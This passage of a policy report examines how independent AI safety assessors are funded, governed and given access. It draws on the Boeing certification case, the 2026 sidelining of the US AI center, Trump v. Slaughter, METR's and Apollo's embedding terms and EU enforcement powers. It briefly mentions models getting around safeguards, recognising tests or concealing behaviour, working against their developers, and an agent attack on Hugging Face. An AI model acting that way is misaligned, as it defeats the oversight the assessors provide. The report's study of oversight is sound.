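When certifying aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to examine everything and because they know the aircraft best. Boeing has always paid its engineers who do this work. The FAA used to appoint them and have them report to FAA specialists, but from 2009 Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

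In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down after the sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and many of the FAA's specialists did not know how it worked when the agency certified the aircraft.

In 2020 the transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported that its investigation had found several cases in which Boeing engineers acting for the FAA had not told the agency about problems. In 2017, for example, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. One of the engineers acting for the FAA accepted the company's plan to leave the repair until 2020, and the FAA learned of the fault only after the first crash. In an internal Boeing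 survey in 2016, 39% of the engineers who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The case suggests that who selects and manages assessors matters, even when the same company pays them throughout. But it is only one case, and much else changed over those years, including Boeing's competition with Airbus. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and they could have done so under the older system too. Flying also became very safe over the decades in which the FAA delegated work to assessors paid by manufacturers.

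The FAA was public and did not depend on Boeing for its budget, yet it missed the fault. A few dozen of its staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing engineers, so it could check little of their work. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which engineers could act on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with them, but Boeing continued to pay their salaries.

### A levy on AI developers

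A government could fund its AI institute by charging AI developers instead of taxpayers. Whether that would bias the institute depends on how much control the developers keep. The most consistent evidence is that checking assessors' work reduces bias. It comes from Gujarat and from laboratory experiments, and it holds even when the client still pays. The 1974 change at S&P shows that payment alone has a modest effect. Nobody has isolated the effect of letting clients choose their assessor, but a client that cannot choose or replace its assessor has lost the easiest way to punish it for an honest assessment.

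A compulsory levy, like a pooled fund or clearinghouse, would take that choice away from developers. If five developers split the UK institute's £66 million budget equally, each would owe £13.2 million, however harsh the report on its model.

How the levy is calculated also matters. If it were 0.1% of revenue and a harsh report cost a developer £2 billion in sales, the institute would lose £2 million, or 3% of its budget, by publishing the report. Parliament could avoid this by fixing the total and dividing it among developers according to their size. A developer that lost sales would then pay less and the others more, but the institute's income would stay the same. A charge for each test would be worse than either kind of levy, because the institute would earn more by finding reasons to test again.

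Even a well-designed levy leaves developers with influence as a group. The Gujarat experiment does not test this, because the researchers raised the money in the central pool and the plants contributed none. An institute funded entirely by the industry might hesitate to publish a finding that could shut down much of the industry. Funding part of the institute's budget from general taxation would reduce that risk, but would expose that part to ordinary budget cuts.

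The drug fees show that developers would probably ask for strict deadlines in return for paying. If a new model earned £20 million a day, holding it back for two weeks of testing would cost its developer £280 million, about 21 times its levy. Developers could therefore offer to pay several times the levy in exchange for a strict deadline and still save money. Ministers might welcome the offer, since it would bring in money and please the industry.

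A levy that expired every five years would give developers more chances to strike such a bargain than a permanent one would. Deadlines may still be reasonable, because a report that arrives a year after a model's release is of little use. But the institute should not lose money for missing a deadline. If time runs out, it could publish the results of the tests it has finished and list the unfinished ones, so that readers do not mistake an incomplete assessment for a reassuring one.

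A levy could also pay for checks like those that were so effective in Gujarat. A tenth of £66 million is about $8.8 million, enough for outsiders to repeat at most eight assessments if each costs $1 million. A separate body, such as a national audit office, should hold that money, because otherwise the institute would choose and pay its own checkers.

Ministers, like developers, could use the budget to put pressure on the institute. Unless the law sent the levy directly to the institute, the money would pass through a government department, and the minister in charge could withhold it after an unwelcome report.

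## Whether governments interfere with public AI institutes

The Trump administration has made the US center much less useful to the public, although nobody has shown that it changed any of the center's findings. In 2026 it removed the center's director after four days, stopped its public reports and kept secret the government's framework for testing new models. American law left nearly all of these decisions to the president and the commerce secretary, and the bill that would give the center a legal basis would change little about that.

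### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden's administration created the center in November 2023, days after he signed an executive order on AI, and put it inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Congress passed no law to establish it, so a later president could close it or change its work by instructing the commerce secretary. Leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details of their models.

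Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for regulation and censorship. He wanted it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

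An elected government may reasonably change an agency's priorities. But defending American companies abroad is hard to combine with judging their products, because a harsh report on an American model would give foreign regulators an argument for stricter rules.

### The events of 2026

In April 2026 the center got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The motive is uncertain, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms the dismissal and reports that the next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

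In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the center's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

In June the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The story came from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, which supports the story.

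The same month, Trump signed an executive order on testing. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a voluntary framework under which developers work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The administration finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had not released it.

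The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under freedom of information law, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, shows that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. The nonprofit's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria known only to powerful officials and companies are "fertile ground for corruption". Even if nobody abuses the framework, customers who hear that a model has passed cannot tell which criteria it met.

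In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices.

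Both stories rest on anonymous sources, and they may describe the same arrangement. The Information cited current officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, while the Associated Press cited two former officials, so the White House has probably tightened its control over the center. It is less clear who now gives the center its orders, or whether those orders concern its findings.

### The government's reasons

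The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official told the same outlet that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. If so, the White House did not take over the center entirely against the department's wishes.

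The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after the president's preferred term for AI, and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

National security is the most plausible defence of the secrecy. A report that explains how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and a developer that knows every test in advance can train its model to pass. These risks justify withholding some details, but not everything. The UK institute also handles secret material, yet it published detailed results and caveats from its Zero Energy test.

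### Why reports of the budget differ

Published figures for the center's 2026 budget range from $10 million to $15 million because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center also received a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years:

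$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The UK institute's budget of about $88 million is nearly nine times the center's appropriation and almost six times the appropriation and loan combined. When the loan runs out, the center's annual funding will fall by a third unless Congress replaces the money.

Nothing suggests that the administration has used the budget to punish the center for a finding. The center was already short of money, and the administration obtained the loan. But a small assessor is easier to ignore. OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both credit the UK institute with finding several weaknesses and the US center with none. The center may have found weaknesses that the developers did not list, but outsiders could learn this only from its reports, which it no longer publishes.

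### Changed, withheld and ignored findings

The Associated Press reports that critics fear officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Neither its report nor any other account of the center's troubles in 2026 gives an example of an altered finding. Transformer's two sources said the center had continued testing models and doing research as before.

There is good evidence that the administration withheld findings, and withholding can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose the center tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds serious weaknesses in four of each. If it publishes only the reports on the Chinese models, readers will learn only about the weaknesses in those models and may conclude that the American ones are safer.

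One publication suggests that this risk is more than theoretical. In July 2026, a month after the reported halt, NIST published the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the results reflected well on American models. One report is weak evidence, and the center may have published it because its British partner wanted to. But if the center regularly made such exceptions, the public would hear from it mainly when its findings suited the government.

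Officials also seem to have given little weight to the center's evaluations. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licenses to export its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. According to Transformer, the center appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

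Ignoring a finding is less serious than changing it. Ministers often have reasons to depart from technical advice, such as the cost to businesses that already use a model. But if the center had published its evaluation, outsiders could have compared it with the decision and asked the government to explain the difference.

Withholding reports also makes altered findings harder to detect, because nobody can challenge a report that only officials have read. While the center published its reports, the UK institute or a developer that had tested the same model could challenge a false result. The lack of evidence for altered findings is therefore less reassuring for the months after June than for the years before.

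### Politicisation or influence

Caroline Siegel Singh, who helped write the clearinghouse proposal, told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should run institutions like the center. Her side argues that moving the center's officials closer to the president aligns its judgements more with his political interests. A harsh report on an American model could embarrass an administration that has told companies to police themselves.

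Others see the move as a way for the center to gain prominence and money. The export decision gives this view some support. If the people with influence over the president decide what happens to a dangerous model, a tester who works close to them may do more good than one who writes careful reports in another department. For example, the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute both influences other agencies and publishes.

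If the White House wanted a stronger center, as the optimistic reading holds, it should soon appoint a permanent director, ask Congress for more money and let the reports resume. By November 8, according to the Associated Press, the center still had no permanent director, was not publishing, and was still allocated $10 million a year. That favours the pessimistic reading, but the plan to move its officials was only a month old, and budgets take longer than that to change.

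### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of removal protection

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies by letting the president dismiss them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law.

Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The court held, by six votes to three, that this limit was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that officers who use some of it act for him, and that he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them at will. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases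 and sues companies, so it uses executive power.

The ruling leaves Congress four possible ways to protect the head of an AI institute:

- **A body without executive power.** The opinion accepts that not every office Congress creates has such power, and it contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A center that tests models with developers' consent and reports the results looks more like the second kind. But the court did not define the boundary, and the US center sits inside a department that the president controls.
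- **A body that works for Congress.** The opinion says that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, already works this way. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss him. An AI institute of this kind could inform Congress and the public, but it could not give developers orders.
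- **A director appointed by a department head.** The court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of certain officials of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the new ruling does not settle whether such limits survive. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, thinks it could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.
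- **A historical exception.** On the same day, the court protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose independence has a long history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, since it faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case. An institute founded in 2023 has no such history.

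Congress would weaken the case for protecting the center's head if it gave the center power to demand developers' models or to license the firms that check them. According to the opinion, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". Congress could instead let a protected body do the testing and have a regulator under the president issue orders, but the testers would then need developers' consent or the regulator's help to get access.

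Fixed terms are still allowed after the ruling but offer little protection. The opinion mentions approvingly James Madison's 1789 proposal for an official with a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Erika McEntarfer's term at the Bureau of Labor Statistics had similar wording, and she was removed before it ended.

Congress can also control how an agency works. It can require the Senate to confirm a director, which might discourage a president from choosing a loyalist. Republican senators' objections helped to block Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer. The Congressional Research Service adds that the court has never questioned the general procedural rules Congress sets for agencies. A duty to publish resembles such a rule, because it governs what the institute does with its findings and leaves the president free to choose who runs it, so it is probably easier to defend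 in court than a limit on dismissal.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, who also helped draft the FRONTIER Act, would give the center a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of the bill that the committee considered in June 2026, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The center could make voluntary testing agreements with developers and assess American and foreign models. A president could then no longer abolish it just by ordering it closed, though the law would expire after five years.

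The bill would do much less to protect the center's judgements. The commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint a suitably qualified director, but the bill sets no term of office and no limits on dismissal. The director "may" publish assessments but would not have to. Any published reports would go through NIST's usual internal review as far as practicable, which protects their quality.

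The center also could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and the information would be exempt from freedom of information requests. This would encourage companies to cooperate. It would also give developers some of the control that OpenAI had over METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, because a useful assessment often depends on what the developer disclosed.

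The bill's most useful provision would require the president's office to include the director in any process it ran on AI policy across agencies, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If a decision like the Mythos and Fable one came up again, officials could still reject the center's advice, but they could not easily leave it out of the discussion.

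The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but this only permits the spending, and Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer explains that House rules stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the center. Even the full $20 million would be less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget.

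The center could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte also proposed removing that cap, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

The bill would also allow, but not require, the secretary of commerce to study whether to move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. The secretary would therefore be judging whether to loosen his own control. The department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with publishing bad news about a growing industry. It has also put pressure on scientists before, as it did over the Hurricane Dorian statement. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have considered other departments, including Energy, which has security expertise and supercomputers.

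The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. It then needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

### Which protections would have stopped the events of 2026

The table sets the main events against the protection most likely to have prevented or exposed each one.

| Event | Protection that might have helped | Would the bill provide it? |
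|---|---|---|
| White House removes the director after four days | Removal only for cause, if courts allowed it | No |
| Commerce Department takes down its page on testing agreements | Duty to publish the agreements | No |
| Administration halts public reports | Duty to publish findings by a deadline | No, publication is optional |
| Officials give the center's evaluations little weight | Right to take part in decisions | Yes |
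| Second director resigns | None directly | No |
| White House keeps the testing framework secret | Duty on the White House to publish it | No |
| White House asks officials to report to it informally | Ban on outside instructions about findings | No |

A duty to publish would have helped most. It would have covered the reports and the testing agreements, and Congress could have extended it to the framework. A rule allowing removal only for cause would have helped Burns if a court had upheld it, but his successor could still have been ordered to stop publishing.

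Founding the center by statute would help protect it from closure, but would not have stopped any of these events, since the administration never tried to close it. Moving it to another department would have made little difference, because the White House was behind most of these events and controls every department. Guaranteed multi-year funding would not have prevented any of them either, though it would let the center keep testing during a government shutdown like the one in 2025.

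A president could still get around a duty to publish by ordering the center to test fewer American models or by classifying the results. The law would therefore need to require the center to list every model it had tested, set a deadline for each report, and name an outsider, such as an inspector general, to review any claim of secrecy. People would then notice a missing report, as they do a delayed unemployment figure. Courts might enforce the deadline, but slowly, so the embarrassment of missing it would probably matter more.

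### The UK institute and an institute in a university

The UK institute also belongs to a ministry, and a minister changed its focus simply by announcing it. Its larger budget and better publishing record do not come from strong legal protection. A British government that wanted to stop its reports could probably do so as quickly as the American one did.

The institute's staff are somewhat safer. By law, British civil servants are hired on merit through open competition, and a new minister does not normally replace them. This tradition is weaker for the most senior officials. In 2022 a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, removed the Treasury's most senior official within days of taking office. Leung, one of the institute's leaders, also advises the prime minister, which ties her to a particular government. This helps the institute while the prime minister values its work, but a successor might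 see her as the last government's adviser.

Singapore's AI safety institute has a different legal form. It is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government designated for the role in 2024. A minister who disliked a report could not dismiss the university's researchers as easily as the White House dismissed Burns, and the researchers could publish in academic journals. The institute itself has less protection, because the government chose the centre and provides much of its money, and could designate another body or stop funding it.

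## Whether assessors get the access and expertise they need

Nobody needs permission to observe the weather, so Bickel and Kim could check The Weather Channel's forecasts using only its public website and readings from nearby weather stations. An AI model runs on its developer's computers, so outsiders can test it before release only if the developer agrees. After release, an assessor can question the model like any other customer, but the developer can close the account, and it doesn't share its training records or unreleased models. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are an exception, because anyone with enough computing power can run them and examine how they work internally.

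Public ownership does not remove this obstacle, since the UK institute and the US center need developers' consent too.

### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose an assessor asks a public chatbot 100 questions about making a toxin, and it refuses every one. The model may not know the answers, its developer may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the questions. Only the first explanation would reassure someone worried about the model being stolen, because a thief could run the model without the filter and train it to stop refusing. To tell the three apart, the assessor needs a version of the model without its safeguards.

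| Access | What an assessor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | What ordinary users can get the product to do | Whether a refusal comes from ignorance, training or a filter |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do for somebody who got around its protections | Whether the model held back because it recognised a test |
| Internal workings | Whether activity inside the model suggests that it recognised a test or concealed something | How the behaviour arose |
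| Training records and earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it | Whether staff noticed and followed the company's rules |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | How the company monitors its models and responds to warnings | Anything that staff leave out |

Outside assessors have mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Late tests also miss the danger from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them. The argument is sound, although Apollo wants more work inside AI companies for itself. METR could correct OpenAI's explanation of the attack only because it had read the agents' transcripts.

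Some of the evidence is also outside the developer's control. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the businesses using a model hold the records of what it does in practice, and that often nobody collects them. It describes how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system, failed to give the state's auditor general complete and timely records, even though both were public bodies.

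Developers have good reason to limit access, because every outsider who holds secret material is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later searched METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor can reduce this risk by working in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, but then the developer can watch the work and end it at any time.

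### The terms that developers set

The UK institute and the US center test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The public knows little about the time, scope or publication rights these agreements provide, especially since the Commerce Department took down its page on some of the American agreements. Developers also expect to decide when outside testing is worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate".

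Private assessors' contracts were mostly confidential until the autumn of 2026. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and some of the terms then became public.

The terms METR got from Anthropic improved within weeks. For one review of the company's August risk report, METR worked only from the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

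On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the closer arrangement. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it could still require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and how its models are built. METR could tell readers whether it thought a removal was justified.

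Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners.

Three weeks later, the first results showed how much a developer can withhold even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help rival developers. METR describes a right to remove "any non-public information", which seems broader than the few categories announced in October.

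METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that it had relied on evidence readers could not see, and disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The removals therefore did not suppress this awkward finding. But METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

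OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developer and whether the company would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
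- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run, but its first assessment is confined to it.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. It will also publish some of what it learns.
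- **Transluce** is the fourth assessor.

Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. For example, an employee may be the only source for a claim that managers ignored a warning.

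Mowshowitz welcomes all this but considers it short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. METR can examine only the chosen run, whereas an employee can follow a suspicion into other projects.

### How the wish to return can soften a report

An assessor that depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid offending its host, even if it wants nothing for itself. Suppose a public institute expects to find twelve weaknesses in each of a developer's next three models, and expects the developer to fix them all. A blunt paragraph in its current report would raise the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points. On average, publishing the paragraph would leave

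0.10 × 36 = 3.6

weaknesses unfixed. An official who cares only about public safety might therefore delete it. A commercial assessor might delete the same paragraph to protect its fees, and a nonprofit to protect its research. The public would read the same softened report in all three cases.

The temptation may even be stronger for a public institute, because it can protect people by reporting weaknesses privately. METR's admission that it worried about discouraging future invitations is the clearest evidence of this pressure. Nobody has measured how often the pressure changes a report, which would require comparing drafts with published versions. Assessors could make that comparison possible by giving their drafts to a third party before the developer sees them.

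Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, suggest other ways to reduce the developer's control. Before testing, an assessor would write down what it wanted to find out and what evidence it needed. A neutral arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes over access. If the developer still withheld something important, the assessor could return a verdict of insufficient evidence. This last proposal needs no new institution, and it would stop a developer from getting a reassuring report by hiding worrying material.

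### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for calling an assessment independent. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has endorsed the standard's key provisions, and the forum's founding members include SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

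An assessor must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally can also examine its internal workings. It needs enough time and computing power to repeat tests and investigate unexpected results. It must control the scope and methods of the assessment and how the results are presented. It must also limit conflicts of interest and explain its methods.

SecureBio has published how it applies the standard. It asks for model versions without safety filters and tells readers which versions it received. It sometimes accepts money from developers to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to hide poor performance, and SecureBio tells readers whether any removal affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions entirely private. A developer may have trained its model on the questions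 that outsiders have seen if the model does much better on those than on the private ones.

AEF-1 gives readers a list of conditions to look for, which they lacked when each contract was different and secret. Its weakness is that the assessor has to ask the developer for these conditions. An assessor can refuse worse terms, but the developer can then hire one that accepts them. METR's November report also shows that when a removal is disclosed, readers learn that evidence is missing but not what it would have shown.

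### Who ran the models in three joint tests

An assessor can be free of the developer and still depend on somebody else. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, analyse this dependence under four headings:

- **Power** covers who decides what to test and who controls the computers, data, money and models.
- **Access** covers the terms on which an assessor can use these things, and for how long.
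- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model.
- **Independence** is whether the assessor can choose, run, publish and continue its tests without anybody's approval.

They applied the scheme to three joint tests that members of the international network of AI safety institutes carried out between November 2024 and July 2025. All ten members of the network have a record for each of the first two tests, and nine have one for the third, which makes 29 records. For each record, three researchers used published reports to note what the institute had designed and whether it had run any models.

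Institutes ran models in all eight cases in which they led a test or part of one, but in only five of the 14 supporting roles the reports describe. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three tests. According to the reports, Kenya and Canada never ran a model. For the third test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own system and provided the scoring instructions.

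The lead institutes had the equipment and the methods, and the others worked on what the lead institutes produced. Developers did not impose this division of labour, at least in the multilingual part of the second test, which used two models with downloadable weights. Any institute with enough computing power could have run them. Since Canada is rich, national wealth does not fully explain the division either.

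The division may have affected quality. In the third test, the AI models' scores differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. The rate was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring, and no Indian institute took part. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division caused the errors, and automatic scoring may be worse in languages with less training data.

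Their evidence has other limits. A report may leave out work that a supporting institute did, and Canada may have been happy to let others run the models. Their definition of independence also includes being able to run and repeat a test, so institutes that never ran one could hardly score well. Still, the ten institutes had very different amounts of control even though all were public. An institute whose government gives it no computing power can contribute to other countries' assessments but can't run its own.

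### Compulsory access in Europe

The European Union has gone furthest towards replacing voluntary access with legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

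An assessor appointed under these powers would not need to please the developer to return. But the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how broad this exclusion is. If it is broad, the Commission could inspect a product on sale but not the internal experiments that produced incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

The code of practice that accompanies the act fills part of this gap. As Koivula and Tlaie note, it sets out when a developer must obtain an independent assessment. A company that signs the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess its most capable models, in addition to running its own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, and for a company that searched early enough but found no qualified evaluator. The second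 exception makes the rule depend on the supply of assessors, and a developer that expected a bad report might not search hard. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it obeys the act.

The Commission does not yet seem to have forced a developer to give access to a model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. It is harder to tell whether the rule on outside evaluators has had any effect, because the leading developers were already hiring some.

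American states are moving in the same direction more slowly. Illinois requires yearly audits, but they will not begin until 2028. A California law of September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified verifiers, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it does not require developers to use one.

### Staff and pay

Legal access is of little use to an institute whose staff don't know what to ask for, and supporters of private assessors doubt that governments can recruit and keep enough specialists. The UK institute, which pays up to £145,000, has to compete with AI companies offering packages worth millions.

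No plausible increase would close that gap. Paying 100 people £1.5 million each would cost £150 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget. Nonprofits could not match such offers either. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. That is about four-fifths of the UK institute's yearly budget, but donors may pay it over several years.

The UK institute has nevertheless recruited more than 100 technical staff, at least five times as many people as Apollo Research had in late 2025. A government can therefore hire enough specialists to run one of the world's larger assessors.

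Other governments may not be able to do what Britain did. The institute started early, had the prime minister's support and could offer work on unreleased models, which few employers outside the developers can. It has recruited people who care more about the work than the money, and there may not be enough of them to staff a dozen institutes. Those who see the job as a "tour of duty" will also leave. The institute's turnover would be better evidence of its expertise than its headcount, because a tester who leaves after 18 months may take knowledge that a new recruit needs a year to acquire.

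Commercial assessors can offer shares as well as salaries, but employees with shares could become rich if a developer bought the company, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Civil servants and nonprofit staff have no shares in their employers, although a developer can still offer them a job.

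Public and private assessors also recruit from the same small group. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found close social ties between evaluators and developers' staff, who often think about AI risks in similar ways. They may therefore overlook the same dangers, which a second assessment by another body would not reveal. Assessors could reduce this problem by hiring from other fields. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including disability specialists in tests of whether a product is safe for disabled people. A bank's fraud investigator or a Kiswahili speaker may notice failures that a machine learning engineer would miss, and would be easier to hire on a government salary.

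## Whether AI safety assessments can be checked against outcomes

Outsiders can check parts of an AI safety assessment, but they cannot check its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, the part that worries governments most. They can score forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, repeat an assessor's measurements, and test whether the assessor notices a flaw planted in a model. In such checks, competent assessors' results have differed by more than nine percentage points on a simple reading test, and one team of auditors did worse than guessing.

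### What makes weather forecasts easy to score

Bickel and colleagues could judge weather forecasters because they had many forecasts, quick outcomes and an agreed measurement. Their study covered 734 stations over 730 days, which allowed up to 535,820 forecasts per provider for each lead time. Every outcome was known within two weeks. "Rain" meant measurable precipitation at a particular station, and the researchers threw out a day's reading if the station had supplied fewer than 21 hourly observations.

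AI safety assessments are hard to check against outcomes. There are few cases to check, as the UK institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and misuse of a model may take years to come to light. It is also hard to agree on what counts as an outcome. A criminal who consulted a chatbot might have succeeded without it, and investigators may never learn that the chatbot was involved.

### Catastrophes are rare

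Suppose an assessor rates many events at probability p, but they really happen at a higher rate r. A checker wants an 80% chance of noticing this, and at most a 5% chance of accusing an accurate assessor. The usual approximation is

cases needed = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))]² ÷ (r − p)²

The last column of the table assumes that the assessor rates 20 such events a year.

| Stated probability | True rate | Cases needed | Years needed |
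|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 47 | 2 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 | 9 |
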